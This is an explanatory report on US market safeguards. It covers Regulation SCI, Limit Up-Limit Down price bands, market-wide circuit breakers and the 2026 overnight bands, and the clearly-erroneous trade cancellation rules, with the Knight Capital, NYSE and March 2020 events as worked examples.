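An operator first has to identify the systems that directly support trading, clearing, order routing, market data, regulation or surveillance. The rule classes some of these as critical, including those that support trading halts, the public price feed, clearing, and the opening, reopening and closing of trading on the exchange that lists a stock. A system is also critical if the market depends on it and has few or no alternatives. The rule covers systems outside these categories only if an attacker could use them to reach the main ones, and they have to meet only its security requirements.

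The operator must then estimate how much capacity it needs and run periodic stress tests. The rule doesn't require testing at a set multiple of past traffic, so the operator decides how extreme a test should be. In Nasdaq's case, a useful test would have included a flood of faulty messages as well as the normal traffic of a busy day.

The operator must test every change to a covered system before use and have internal controls over changes. These duties relate most closely to what went wrong at Knight, where a technician missed one server and nobody checked. The operator also sends the SEC a quarterly report on completed and planned material changes. Once a year, reviewers with suitable experience and no stake in the result assess the systems. Their report goes to senior management, then to the board and the SEC.

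Most of these duties require written policies "reasonably designed" to achieve a result. Policies on capacity and resilience count as reasonable under the rule if they follow recognised industry standards. An outage alone is therefore not a breach. The SEC has to show that the operator's policies were inadequate or that it did not follow them.

### Acting on a failure and reporting it

Each operator must name the managers responsible for each system and have a procedure for alerting them quickly. The reporting deadlines start when one of these managers has a reasonable basis to conclude that a system has failed, broken the rules or suffered an intrusion. If staff take an hour to recognise a fault, the deadline for the first report is an hour later too.

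| Deadline | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Notify the SEC, by phone or in writing |
| Promptly | Tell affected members which system has failed and what happened, or tell all members if the event is major |
| Within 24 hours | Send the SEC a written notice with the likely effect on the market, as far as it is known |
| Until the fault is fixed | Give the SEC and members regular updates |
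| Within 30 days, if the case is still open | Send the SEC an interim report |
| Within five business days of fixing the fault and closing the investigation | Send the SEC a final report, including an estimate of what others lost |

If a fault has little or no effect, the operator only records it and, if it is a disruption or intrusion, includes it in a quarterly summary. The operator can delay telling members about an intrusion if the news would help the attacker.

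The operator must begin correcting the problem at once and, at a minimum, reduce the harm to investors and the market. The rule does not specify when the operator should stop trading, so an exchange whose halt system has failed, for instance, has to decide for itself whether to keep the market open.

### Recovery times and drills

Regulation SCI requires backup systems far enough away to survive whatever disables the main site. The operator's plans must aim to restore critical systems within two hours and trading by the next business day after a "wide-scale disruption", such as a regional storm or power failure. The regulation sets no recovery time for a software fault at one exchange, although such faults caused both the 2013 and 2015 outages.

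A backup site is of little use if brokers cannot connect to it. When Hurricane Sandy reached New York in October 2012, US stock markets closed for two days, partly because many firms were not ready to use the NYSE's backup arrangements. Regulation SCI therefore requires each operator to choose the members it would need for an orderly market and make them take part in a test at least once a year. This requirement can apply to ordinary broker-dealers, but only as participants in an operator's test.

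Operators must also coordinate their drills across the industry. They had until 3 November 2016 to do so, a year longer than for the rest of the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*. SIFMA organises a joint test and announced the latest in an October 2026 press release, carried by Traders Magazine as *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test*. A scheduled drill can show that firms can reach a backup site, but it is a weaker test of whether staff would decide to switch to one during a confusing fault in the middle of the day.

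### The NYSE outage, July 2015

On the evening of 7 July 2015, the NYSE installed new software on one of its trading units, the systems that match orders, to prepare for an industry test of more precise timestamps. The next morning, the unit had trouble communicating with the gateways through which customers send orders, because the gateways did not have a compatible configuration. Technicians updated the gateways before the market opened, but according to the NYSE, the update caused more communication problems later that morning. The NYSE suspended trading at 11:32 a.m., cancelled its open orders, and reopened at 3:10 p.m.

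The sequence resembles Knight's. New software was running on only part of the system, the first signs of trouble came before the open, and an attempted repair caused more problems. But the NYSE was able to stop its own trading completely, and other exchanges continued to trade NYSE-listed stocks because the public price feed was working.

The two outages lasted about the same time but had very different effects. The market could manage without the NYSE for an afternoon, but not without a data processor that few investors had heard of. The NYSE reopened 50 minutes before its 4 p.m. closing auction, which sets the official closing price of its stocks. It would have been harder to replace during the auction.

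The SEC had adopted Regulation SCI before this outage, but operators did not have to comply until 3 November 2015, according to its *Spotlight on Regulation SCI*. The outage is therefore a poor test of whether the rule works.

### The attempt to add large brokers

On 15 March 2023 the SEC (2023) proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest broker-dealers. The rule would have covered any firm with at least 5 per cent of the total assets of all US broker-dealers, or with a large enough share of trading in listed stocks, options, US Treasury securities or the debt of federal agencies. According to WilmerHale (2023), the SEC expected five firms to meet the asset threshold, each with more than $300 billion in assets.

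Knight would have been far too small to meet the asset threshold. The trading threshold was 10 per cent of average daily dollar volume, and Knight's share of the stock market would have put it close to that. If the rule had covered Knight in 2012, the firm would have had to test changes to its router and control how staff installed them, but it would still not have needed a limit on its total position.

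The proposal would also have required every covered organisation to keep an inventory of its systems and oversee outside suppliers, including cloud providers. It passed by three votes to two, according to the law firm Sidley (2023), and Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against it. They also opposed a cybersecurity rule proposed at the same time, partly because it overlapped with other SEC proposals.

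The paperwork would have been modest for firms of this size. In 2024 the SEC estimated that a newly covered organisation spends about 694 hours writing its policies on capacity and resilience, and about 474 hours a year reporting events. These figures leave out backup sites and better testing, which could cost much more.

The SEC withdrew 14 proposed rules on 12 June 2025, and the law firm Proskauer lists the Regulation SCI amendments among them. The SEC gave no reason and said it would have to issue a new proposal to return to the subject (Tang and Schmieder, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules*). The definitions that determine who is covered had not changed in 2026 by mid-July and still left out ordinary broker-dealers.

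### The EU's resilience rules

Article 48 of MiFID II requires EU trading venues to have resilient systems with enough capacity for peak traffic, to test them fully and to have plans for continuing after a failure. RTS 7, the regulation that also requires a kill functionality, requires a venue's systems to handle at least twice the highest number of messages per second of the previous five years. It also requires the venue to be able to resume trading within about two hours of a disruptive incident and lose almost no data.

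The EU's recovery target is stricter than the American one because it applies even without a regional disaster. Both the Nasdaq and NYSE outages would have missed it by more than an hour. The EU has also gone further in covering brokers. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has set common rules on technology risk for investment firms and trading venues.

### Has Regulation SCI reduced outages?

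The best evidence in the rule's favour comes from March 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy trading. In its 2023 proposal, the SEC cited an article by Shane Remolina, which noted that the stock exchanges had no outages that month, in contrast to the "glitches" of the 2000s. The SEC also cited FINRA, which credited Regulation SCI among other protections. This evidence covers only one month, and exchanges had many commercial reasons to improve their technology over the same period. FINRA is also not an independent judge, because it has to follow the rule itself.

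Serious faults have continued since the rule took effect, including one at the NYSE's opening in 2023 and another in the price bands for NYSE-listed stocks in 2024. In March 2018 the NYSE and two sister exchanges paid $14 million to settle SEC charges over several episodes. One charge, the first under Regulation SCI, was that two of the exchanges had inadequate backup and recovery plans.

The SEC's figures do not show a trend. Its 2024 statement assumed that each of the 48 covered organisations has five events a year with more than a trivial effect, or about 240 in total. The SEC uses this number to estimate paperwork, and it carried the estimate per organisation over from the previous version. Comparing recent years with those before 2015 would be difficult anyway, because mandatory reporting can raise the number of recorded faults even if systems are improving.

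The reports that could show whether the rule has made failures rarer or shorter go to the SEC, which treats them as confidential. They give the time each fault ended, the systems it affected and the estimated losses. The SEC could publish yearly totals and typical recovery times without naming the exchanges or revealing weaknesses an attacker could use. Until it does, outsiders can count only the outages that become public, which are too few to answer the question.

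## Pausing a single stock or the whole market after a price move

Exchanges can stop trading after a sudden price move without first finding out what caused it. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) pauses trading in a single stock, and market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all stocks. Both respond only to prices, so a software fault, a typing error or a pandemic can trigger them. This makes them fast and predictable but limits what they can detect.

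### How LULD sets its price bands

LULD is a joint plan of the exchanges and FINRA, and it applies to every venue that trades listed stocks. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) includes the plan's current text.

The processors that run the public price feeds calculate a price band for each stock during the regular trading day. They start from a reference price, which is the simple average of eligible trade prices over the previous five minutes. A trade of 100 shares therefore counts as much as one of 10,000.

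The processor recalculates the average continuously but changes the band only if the average has moved at least 1 per cent from the current reference price and that reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds. If nobody trades the stock for five minutes, the old reference price remains.

The band's width depends on the stock's tier and its closing price the day before. Tier 1 contains stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, and heavily traded exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

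| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band, each way | Tier 2 band, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Below $0.75 | 75 per cent or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75 per cent or 15 cents, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less. Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily return of an index, have wider bands all day. A fund that aims for three times the return has a band three times as wide.

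### One stock, step by step

Suppose a Tier 1 stock closed at $40 yesterday and has traded at about $40 all morning. Its bands are $38 and $42. If the five-minute average price drifts down to $39.70, the bands don't change. At $39.60 the average has fallen by 1 per cent, so the processor issues new bands of $37.62 and $41.58.

Now suppose that the bands are still $38 and $42 when a very large sell order arrives at 11 a.m.

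| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The order uses up every bid at $38 or above, and the rest of it remains on offer at $38. The stock enters a limit state. |
| 11:00:15 | Some of the shares are still on offer at $38, so the listing exchange declares a trading pause. |
| 11:05:15 | The listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction. |
| A moment later | The auction produces a price of $36, and the processor issues new bands of $34.20 and $37.80. |

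Trading continues during the 15 seconds of the limit state. Anyone can buy at $38, but nobody can sell for less, and the processor stops updating the bands. If buyers take every share on offer at $38, or the sellers cancel, the limit state ends and the processor immediately calculates new bands. The delay gives buyers a chance to respond to a brief shortage of bids, so a single mistaken order may not cause a pause.

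During the pause, traders on all venues can display bids and offers but cannot trade. The bands do not apply to the reopening auction, so the stock in the example could fall to $36. LULD slows a large price change but does not prevent it.

Trading in a stock can also stall without reaching a limit state. If the highest bid is $37.50 and the lowest offer is $39, the bid is below the $38 band and nobody can sell to that buyer. Under the plan, this is a straddle state. It does not lead to an automatic pause, but the listing exchange may declare one if trading looks abnormal.

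If a pause falls in the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange goes straight to its closing auction. If the listing exchange's systems fail, other venues must wait at least ten minutes from the start of the pause before resuming trading. The bands are then three times their normal width for the first 30 seconds of resumed trading.

### What LULD replaced, and how it has changed

The exchanges filed the LULD plan in April 2011 to replace the pilot programme of single-stock pauses, according to the Federal Register. The plan kept the pilot's five-minute halt and reopening procedure, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. Because LULD blocks extreme trades, the exchanges should have fewer to cancel.

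LULD began on 8 April 2013. According to a paper by SEC staff, it at first covered only Tier 1 stocks and did not operate just after the open or just before the close. That first phase would have done little against Knight's router, which began trading at the open and affected many smaller stocks. After Knight's failure, the Industry Working Group asked for the second phase, covering Tier 2 and the full trading day, to start sooner than planned.

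The plan faced its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US stocks opened sharply lower after a slump in China. The listing exchanges declared more than a thousand pauses that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and some funds were paused several times. Many funds traded for a while at far less than the value of the shares they held. The market-wide breakers did not trip because the S&P 500 fell by less than 6 per cent.

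One cause was how LULD set the first reference price of the day. If the listing exchange opened a stock with quotes but no trade, the processor used the midpoint of the bid and the offer. With a bid of $20 and an offer of $40, a stock worth $38 would have had a reference price of $30. Even with a 10 per cent band, nobody could have bought it for more than $33. The exchanges changed this rule in 2016, and the processor now uses the previous day's closing price.

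Reopening was also a weakness. Other venues could start trading a stock ten minutes after a pause began, even if the listing exchange had not reopened it. With few buyers and sellers, the price could jump and cause another pause. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) ended this arrangement, so other venues now have to wait for the listing exchange to reopen the stock unless that exchange's systems have failed. The summary on the LULD Plan website still describes the old procedure, but the text of the plan takes precedence.

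Exchanges also strengthened their reopening auctions by setting price limits, called collars. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price inside the collar, the exchange extends the auction and widens the collar. March 2020 provided a rough test of this method, because NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange used it after the market-wide halts and Nasdaq did not yet do so. Funds whose auctions had extendable collars were less likely to pause again within five or 30 minutes, though the exchanges list different funds, which may explain part of the difference. Nasdaq has since adopted the method.

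The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made LULD permanent. It also removed the doubled bands in the first 15 minutes of the day and, for Tier 2 stocks above $3, near the close. The narrower bands took effect on 24 February 2020, two weeks before the first market-wide halt in more than 22 years.

### From 10, 20 and 30 per cent to 7, 13 and 20

The exchanges created the market-wide breakers after the Dow fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987. They have changed the triggers several times, usually because the triggers had proved too low or too high in the last large fall. The fullest history is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request.

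The first triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, equal to about 12 and 19 per cent in 1988. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but on 27 October that year a fall of only 4.54 per cent halted trading at 2:36 p.m. The market reopened at 3:06, fell further, and closed for the day at 3:30.

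SEC staff concluded that the triggers were much too low. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the market showed little sign of running out of buyers. The MWCB Working Group also reported a belief that the two triggers were so close together that they may have added to the selling, since traders knew the second one would close the market. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to triggers of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

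In the May 2010 crash, the Dow fell about 9 per cent without triggering a market-wide halt. The 2012 redesign lowered the triggers, shortened the halts and allowed them later in the afternoon.

| | Rules from 1998 | Rules approved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow, 30 companies | S&P 500, about 500 companies |
| How often the trigger values change | Every quarter | Every day |
| First level | 10 per cent: one hour, or 30 minutes from 2:00 to 2:30 p.m.; no halt after 2:30 | 7 per cent: 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
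| Second level | 20 per cent: two hours, or one hour from 1:00 to 2:00 p.m.; after 2:00, the market closes | 13 per cent: 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
| Third level | 30 per cent: the market closes for the day | 20 per cent: the market closes for the day |

If the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 yesterday, trading pauses today if the index falls to 5,580, pauses again at 5,220 and stops for the rest of the day at 4,800. The first two levels can each halt trading only once a day, so trading continues if the index recovers from 5,580 and then falls back to it.

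The 3:25 p.m. cut-off leaves time for the market to reopen. A halt that begins just before 3:25 ends just before 3:40, about 20 minutes before the close. After 3:25, a fall of 13 per cent causes no halt, but a fall of 20 per cent still closes the market.

Using the S&P 500 also made it easier to coordinate with other markets, because the most widely traded US stock index futures follow it. The MWCB Working Group considered replacing the index with a traded product, such as a future or a fund, but decided against it because a temporary shortage of buyers in that one product could halt the whole market by mistake.

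### The four halts of March 2020

The new market-wide triggers were not set off for seven years after LULD began. Then a sell-off driven by fear of Covid-19 set off the first level four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01 per cent | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58 per cent | −9.5 per cent |
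| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18 per cent | −12 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83 per cent | −5.2 per cent |

One processor receives a new value for the S&P 500 every second and compares it with the day's triggers for a market-wide halt. When the index crosses a trigger, the processor sends out a message, and each listing exchange halts the stocks it lists. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges hold reopening auctions. Other exchanges don't trade a stock until they receive its LULD bands, so the market reopens stock by stock.

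The MWCB Working Group found that the halts worked as intended. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading promptly, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On 16 March, most of those stocks had not completed their opening auctions when the halt began. Total auction volumes on the days with early halts were still similar to those at a normal opening in January.

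Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached their public feed after the halts began, and the group asked all markets to reduce such late trades. It also recommended a second, independent calculation of the S&P 500 and a rule requiring important firms to join a yearly test of the breakers.

It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The group measured how much quoted prices jumped from second to second and found that the jumps soon shrank to a size typical of that turbulent spring, which it took as a sign that the halts had helped. But the first minutes of trading are normally volatile, so prices might have settled without a halt. The group was also assessing breakers that its own members, the exchanges, run. Six financial firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Virtu, advised it.

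The academic study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* deals with this problem better by using a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change after an event with the change in a similar group that the event did not affect. It found that volatility and the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best offer) rose just after the market reopened. Trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. The study concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

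The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a similar conclusion in its paper *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022). According to Investment Executive, its researchers found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts, but spreads widened. Trading soon after a reopening therefore cost investors more, even if the halt made prices more reliable.

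Traders may rush to sell before a halt locks them in, and so help to trigger it. In 2016 a committee advising the SEC suggested raising the first trigger back to 10 per cent because of this "magnet" effect, citing evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market approached a 7 per cent limit. The MWCB Working Group found no such effect in March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent and then rebounded, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the second trigger without reaching it.

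Two near misses are weak evidence, and three of the halts came too soon after the open for anyone to observe a rush. But the case for raising the trigger is no stronger. By the group's 2021 count, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent within a day only 16 times since 1962, so the current trigger seldom interrupts trading.

### Futures and the people who decide

Stock index futures let traders bet on the S&P 500 when the stock market is shut. If futures kept trading during a halt in stocks, selling could move to futures. CME Group, which runs the main contract, therefore stops trading in its stock index futures whenever the market-wide breakers halt stocks.

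In March 2020 CME did this by hand. As the index's fall approached 7 per cent, the NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses. CME's staff heard each halt announced on the call and stopped the futures about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, and CME cancelled none of them. The delay did little harm, but the link between the two automatic systems depended on staff hearing the announcement by phone.

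CME's overnight price limit, which stopped the main contract from trading more than 5 per cent down, caused more concern. The contract had hit that limit before three of the four halts, so traders could not tell how much further stocks would fall at the open. In October 2020 CME widened the limit to 7 per cent, matching the fall that triggers the first halt in stocks, and added a narrower moving limit of 3.5 per cent. It also agreed to reopen futures ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before stocks, so that traders have a price to guide them in the auctions.

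No official has to approve a market-wide halt. The first three steps of an ordinary LULD pause are also automatic: the processor sets the band, the quotes create the limit state, and the listing exchange must declare the pause after 15 seconds. The listing exchange uses its judgement only in unusual cases, such as a straddle state. It can also halt a stock for other reasons, such as important company news, and exchange rules require other exchanges to follow, as MIAX's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) explains.

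People have more influence over the design. A committee with one member from each exchange and FINRA runs the LULD plan, and the SEC has to approve changes. Brokers, other trading firms and investors sit on an advisory committee, where they can comment but not vote.

### Overnight trading

Most of the changes in 2025 and 2026 concern the hours when neither system operates. The SEC approved a 22-hour trading day for NYSE Arca in February 2025 and near-continuous weekday trading for Nasdaq in April 2026. In July, the SIP Operating Committees announced that the price feeds could also run longer (*SIPs Receive SEC Approval for Extended Trading Hours Initiative*, 2026).

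The exchanges scheduled the first overnight session for 9 p.m. on Sunday, 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Cboe's EDGX exchange had also announced longer hours, according to EconoTimes' *Several U.S. Exchanges Target 23-Hour Trading From Dec. 6* (2026), while two smaller exchanges, MEMX and 24X, had made their plans conditional on approvals and market infrastructure being ready.

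In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They differ from the daytime bands in three main ways.

- **They do not move.** The listing exchange sets them once, using the official closing price and the latest price at 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 per cent below whichever of the two is lower, and the upper band is 20 per cent above whichever is higher.
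- **They have a minimum width.** For stocks that closed at $1 or more, each band is at least $3 from the reference price. For cheaper stocks it is at least $1 away.
- **They do not cause a pause.** Venues refuse trades outside the band, and trading continues inside it. The listing exchange may choose to halt a stock, but the halt then lasts until at least 4 a.m.

If the $40 stock rose to $42 by 7:45 p.m. on good news, it could trade overnight between $32 and $50.40. A $5 stock could trade between $2 and $8, or 60 per cent either way. These limits are weak, but the exchanges preferred to refuse trades outside them without pausing the stock, because they expect so few overnight traders that a reopening auction might not produce a sensible price.

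The bands will probably affect little trading at first. The exchanges studied data from Blue Ocean, an alternative trading system that already operates at night. They estimated that on an average night the bands would affect about one security, accounting for less than 0.1 per cent of volume. Blue Ocean rejects orders more than 20 per cent from its own reference price, so the exchanges could not tell from its data how many orders traders might send at more extreme prices. Overnight trading made up only 0.8 per cent of US trading in the second quarter of 2026, but that was eight times its share in 2021.

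The new bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company announcements. LULD runs only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., which leaves the early morning and the evening session without bands. The market-wide breakers do not operate at night either, because the processor starts tracking the S&P 500 for them at 9:30 a.m. If bad news arrived at midnight, index futures could stop at their 7 per cent limit while individual stocks kept falling towards a 20 per cent loss. The trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* had already called for stock and futures markets to coordinate their halts outside regular hours.

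The exchanges describe the overnight bands as a first phase. They plan to collect data and propose bands that move and may be narrower, aiming to introduce them by the fourth quarter of 2027.

### Why heavy trading can go unnoticed

LULD compares a stock's price with its recent average, so a large move may not trigger a pause if it happens steadily. Suppose a faulty program pushes the $40 stock up by 40 cents a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average trails the price by about $1, and the delay in updating the reference price adds roughly 40 cents to that gap. The upper band is about $2 above the reference price, so the stock never reaches it. After half an hour the stock costs $52, and no pause has occurred.

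The faulty program's own trades also move the average. If it makes 80 of the 100 trades in a five-minute period, those trades carry 80 per cent of the weight in the reference price, regardless of their size. On 1 August 2012, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume in 37 stocks. LULD would have compared many of Knight's trades with an average made up largely of its earlier ones.

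Many of the stocks Knight traded barely moved in price. Its unwanted positions in 154 stocks averaged about $43 million each, and they could reach that size without moving the price much where enough other investors were willing to trade. Neither LULD nor the market-wide breakers track a firm's position. The market-wide breakers also respond only to falls, so a program that just bought stocks could not trigger them.

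Narrower bands would have caught more of Knight's trades, but they would also pause many stocks on ordinary mornings. A trigger based on volume would suit a fault like Knight's better, although heavy volume is often genuine. On 28 February 2020, investors traded 19.4 billion US shares, then the second-highest total on record, partly because funds were adjusting to changes in widely followed indexes. A volume trigger might have halted the market unnecessarily that day. Even when it detected a real fault, it would stop every other investor from trading the stock.

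After Knight's failure, the Industry Working Group considered whether to change the single-stock pauses or the LULD plan and found no obvious changes to make.

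## Cancelling erroneous trades after they have been made

A pause stops further trading in a stock but leaves earlier trades in place unless an exchange cancels them as clearly erroneous. After Knight's failure, the NYSE examined trading in about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six.

### How the procedure works

An exchange can review a trade on its own initiative or at the request of a member firm. The firm generally has to ask within 30 minutes of the trade.

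FINRA reviews trades made off the exchanges, under its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. A FINRA officer normally starts the review. A firm can request a review if a fault in its own technology caused a trade outside the LULD price bands, but it must certify that the fault was genuine.

The reviewer compares the disputed price with a reference price, usually the last sale reported on any venue before the trade. The trade counts as clearly erroneous if the two prices differ by at least a set percentage.

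| Reference price, or number of stocks affected within five minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Outside those hours |
|---|---|---|
| $25 or less | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Above $50 | 3 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 to 19 stocks | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 20 or more stocks | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |

In August 2012 the daytime percentages applied to most stocks. Since October 2022 they have applied only to the few securities that LULD does not cover.

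If fewer than five stocks are involved, the reviewer may also consider other factors, such as company news or a recent trading halt. For events involving five or more stocks, the reviewer decides based on the percentage alone.

FINRA's officer should generally rule within 30 minutes of learning of the trade or, in extraordinary circumstances, by the start of trading the next day. If the officer cancels the trade, the shares go back to the seller and the money to the buyer. FINRA notifies both firms, and the one that loses out can usually appeal, but neither can appeal a ruling that FINRA made jointly with an exchange. This rules out most appeals after a large error, because FINRA and the exchanges must coordinate their response when 20 or more stocks are involved.

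### Why only six stocks qualified

The rules in force on 1 August 2012 came from the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), an order issued four months after the flash crash. Exchanges could previously choose a higher threshold for cancelling trades than the standard one, and on the day of the crash they chose 60 per cent. The order removed that choice for events involving five or more stocks, and set the threshold at 30 per cent for events involving 20 or more stocks.

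A fault that affects more stocks can therefore leave the firm with less protection. If Knight's router had disrupted a single $60 stock, an exchange could have cancelled purchases at $61.80 or above. Because it disrupted more than 20 stocks, the cut-off for a $60 stock was $78. (A separate test, based on the price that triggered the pause, applied to stocks that had just been paused.)

FINRA treats large events differently because, according to its rule, they can involve so many trades that market participants need to know at once which ones will stand. A high threshold also makes exchanges less likely to cancel trades during a genuine market fall. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned in 2010 that a trader could deliberately disrupt one more stock to push an event into the 30 per cent category. The SEC replied that it would pursue any such manipulation.

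The rules' provision for system malfunctions did not help Knight either, because the 2010 order limited it to the exchange's own systems.

Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* lists the cut-off prices for the six stocks, all below $6. The NYSE cancelled trades in Wizzard Software at $4.68 or above, which implies a reference price of $3.60. If Knight's router had bought 100 Wizzard shares at $14 and another 100 at $4.67, and the stock had then returned to $3.60, the NYSE would have cancelled the first trade but let the second stand, leaving Knight with a $107 loss.

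| | Bought at $14 | Bought at $4.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference price | 289 per cent | 29.7 per cent |
| Decision | Cancelled | Stands |
| Knight's loss | None | $107 |
| Effect on the seller | Returns $1,400 and takes back shares worth $360 | Keeps $467 for shares worth $360 |

If the router had paid one cent more for the second 100 shares, Knight would have had no loss on them.

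Cancelling trades caused by one firm's faulty software can also turn another trader's profit into a loss. Suppose the seller at $14 owned no Wizzard shares and sold 100 short, then bought 100 at $4.50 to close the position. The trader expects a profit of $950. The exchange cancels the sale at $14, but the purchase stands because $4.50 is below the cut-off. The trader is left with 100 shares bought for $450 and worth $360, a loss of $90.

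Knight had been treated more generously about a decade earlier, when it mistakenly sold 1 million of its own shares and officials agreed to void the trades, according to It's a Weird Weird Weird World (2012), a blog that quoted a Bloomberg report.

### Fixed numbers or case-by-case judgement

Knight wanted to cancel many more trades, but the SEC followed the rules, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Schapiro later defended the decision at an industry meeting, saying she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

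Cancelling more of the trades would have spared Knight at a small average cost to each firm on the other side. Knight lost $461 million on 4 million trades, or about $115 a trade. Few of those firms would have noticed that amount, but the total nearly destroyed Knight. The newspaper also reported that, according to experts, Knight's loss of capital worried regulators more than the flash crash had.

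But the average does not show how cancellation would have affected each trading firm. Suppose a market maker sold Knight 100 shares at $20.00 and bought 100 from someone else at $19.98, earning $2. If the exchange cancelled only the sale, the market maker would be left with about $2,000 of shares it did not want. Cancelling all of Knight's erroneous trades would have moved a position of up to $6.65 billion from Knight to many other firms, some of which might not have learned of it for hours.

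As the SEC explained in 2010, exchanges traditionally cancelled a trade only when its price was so far from the market price that both sides should have suspected an error. Someone who sold shares to Knight at the ordinary market price could not have known that a faulty router was buying them. If exchanges cancelled such sales, no trade would be final until the exchange had checked whether the other firm's software was working.

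If exchanges cancelled trades more freely, some traders could also exploit the rules. A buyer could accept a suspiciously cheap offer, wait to see how the price moves, and ask for a cancellation only if the trade loses money. Options exchanges now discourage this by letting only the seller claim an error when the price is unusually low.

The flash crash had shown that discretion over which trades to cancel can add to a crisis. Trading firms did not know which of their trades would stand until the exchanges had agreed on a percentage threshold for cancelling them. The exchange operator BATS told the SEC that choosing the percentage had caused the delay. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Breaking Bad Trades* (2013), a statement by a group of academics and former officials, argued that such uncertainty makes traders less willing to buy and sell when their trading is most needed.

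After Knight's failure, the Industry Working Group discussed changing some of the percentages but recommended no major change. Its members agreed that the rules had to stay numerical, because discretion would make disruptions more likely and more severe. The members included Knight's rivals and trading partners, who had an interest in keeping their profits from its error, though any of them could have been the next to need relief.

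Two years earlier, Knight had asked the SEC for more flexibility, arguing that exchanges should follow principles instead of numerical thresholds, especially for thinly traded stocks and after important news. It also joined Getco, BlackRock and the brokerage Newedge in proposing that exchanges correct the price of a bad trade without cancelling it. A price correction keeps a trader's hedge in place, but it would have done little for Knight in 2012 because most of Knight's trades were already near the market price and the firm would still have owned the shares.

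Fixed thresholds still leave the exchanges some judgement. In an event involving 20 or more stocks, the exchanges choose the period to review and the reference prices. BlackRock objected to this in 2010, and BATS acknowledged that the new rules would not give traders complete certainty. Fixed thresholds also create arbitrary results near the cut-off, such as the one-cent difference in the Wizzard example. They are still better for an error like Knight's, because traders can work out while the market is open whether their trades are likely to be cancelled.

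The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee preferred to prevent bad trades and wanted price bands on all financial instruments and venues. It would have let individual traders choose to trade outside the bands and accept the consequences.

### How price bands narrowed the rules

LULD put price bands on most US stocks in 2013, but for nine years an exchange could still cancel a trade made inside a band. For example, a $100 stock with a 5 per cent band could trade at $104, but that trade could be cancelled because the cancellation threshold for a single stock at that price was 3 per cent. Two commenters had asked the exchanges to treat trades inside the bands as final from the start, but the exchanges decided to watch how the bands and the cancellation rules worked together first.

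The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) resolved the conflict, made the 2010 pilot permanent from 1 October 2022 and ended most daytime cancellations. A trade inside the bands now stands, with a few exceptions. Other exchanges and FINRA adopted largely identical rules so that a stock would get the same treatment everywhere.

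An exchange can still review a daytime trade in the following cases.

- **LULD does not cover it.** Examples include rights and warrants (which let the holder buy shares at a set price) and trades in the listing exchange's opening auction. The percentages in the first table still apply to these.
- **It should not have been possible.** A technical fault may let a trade through outside the bands or after the listing exchange has halted the stock. The exchanges dealt with cases of this kind in 2023 and 2024.
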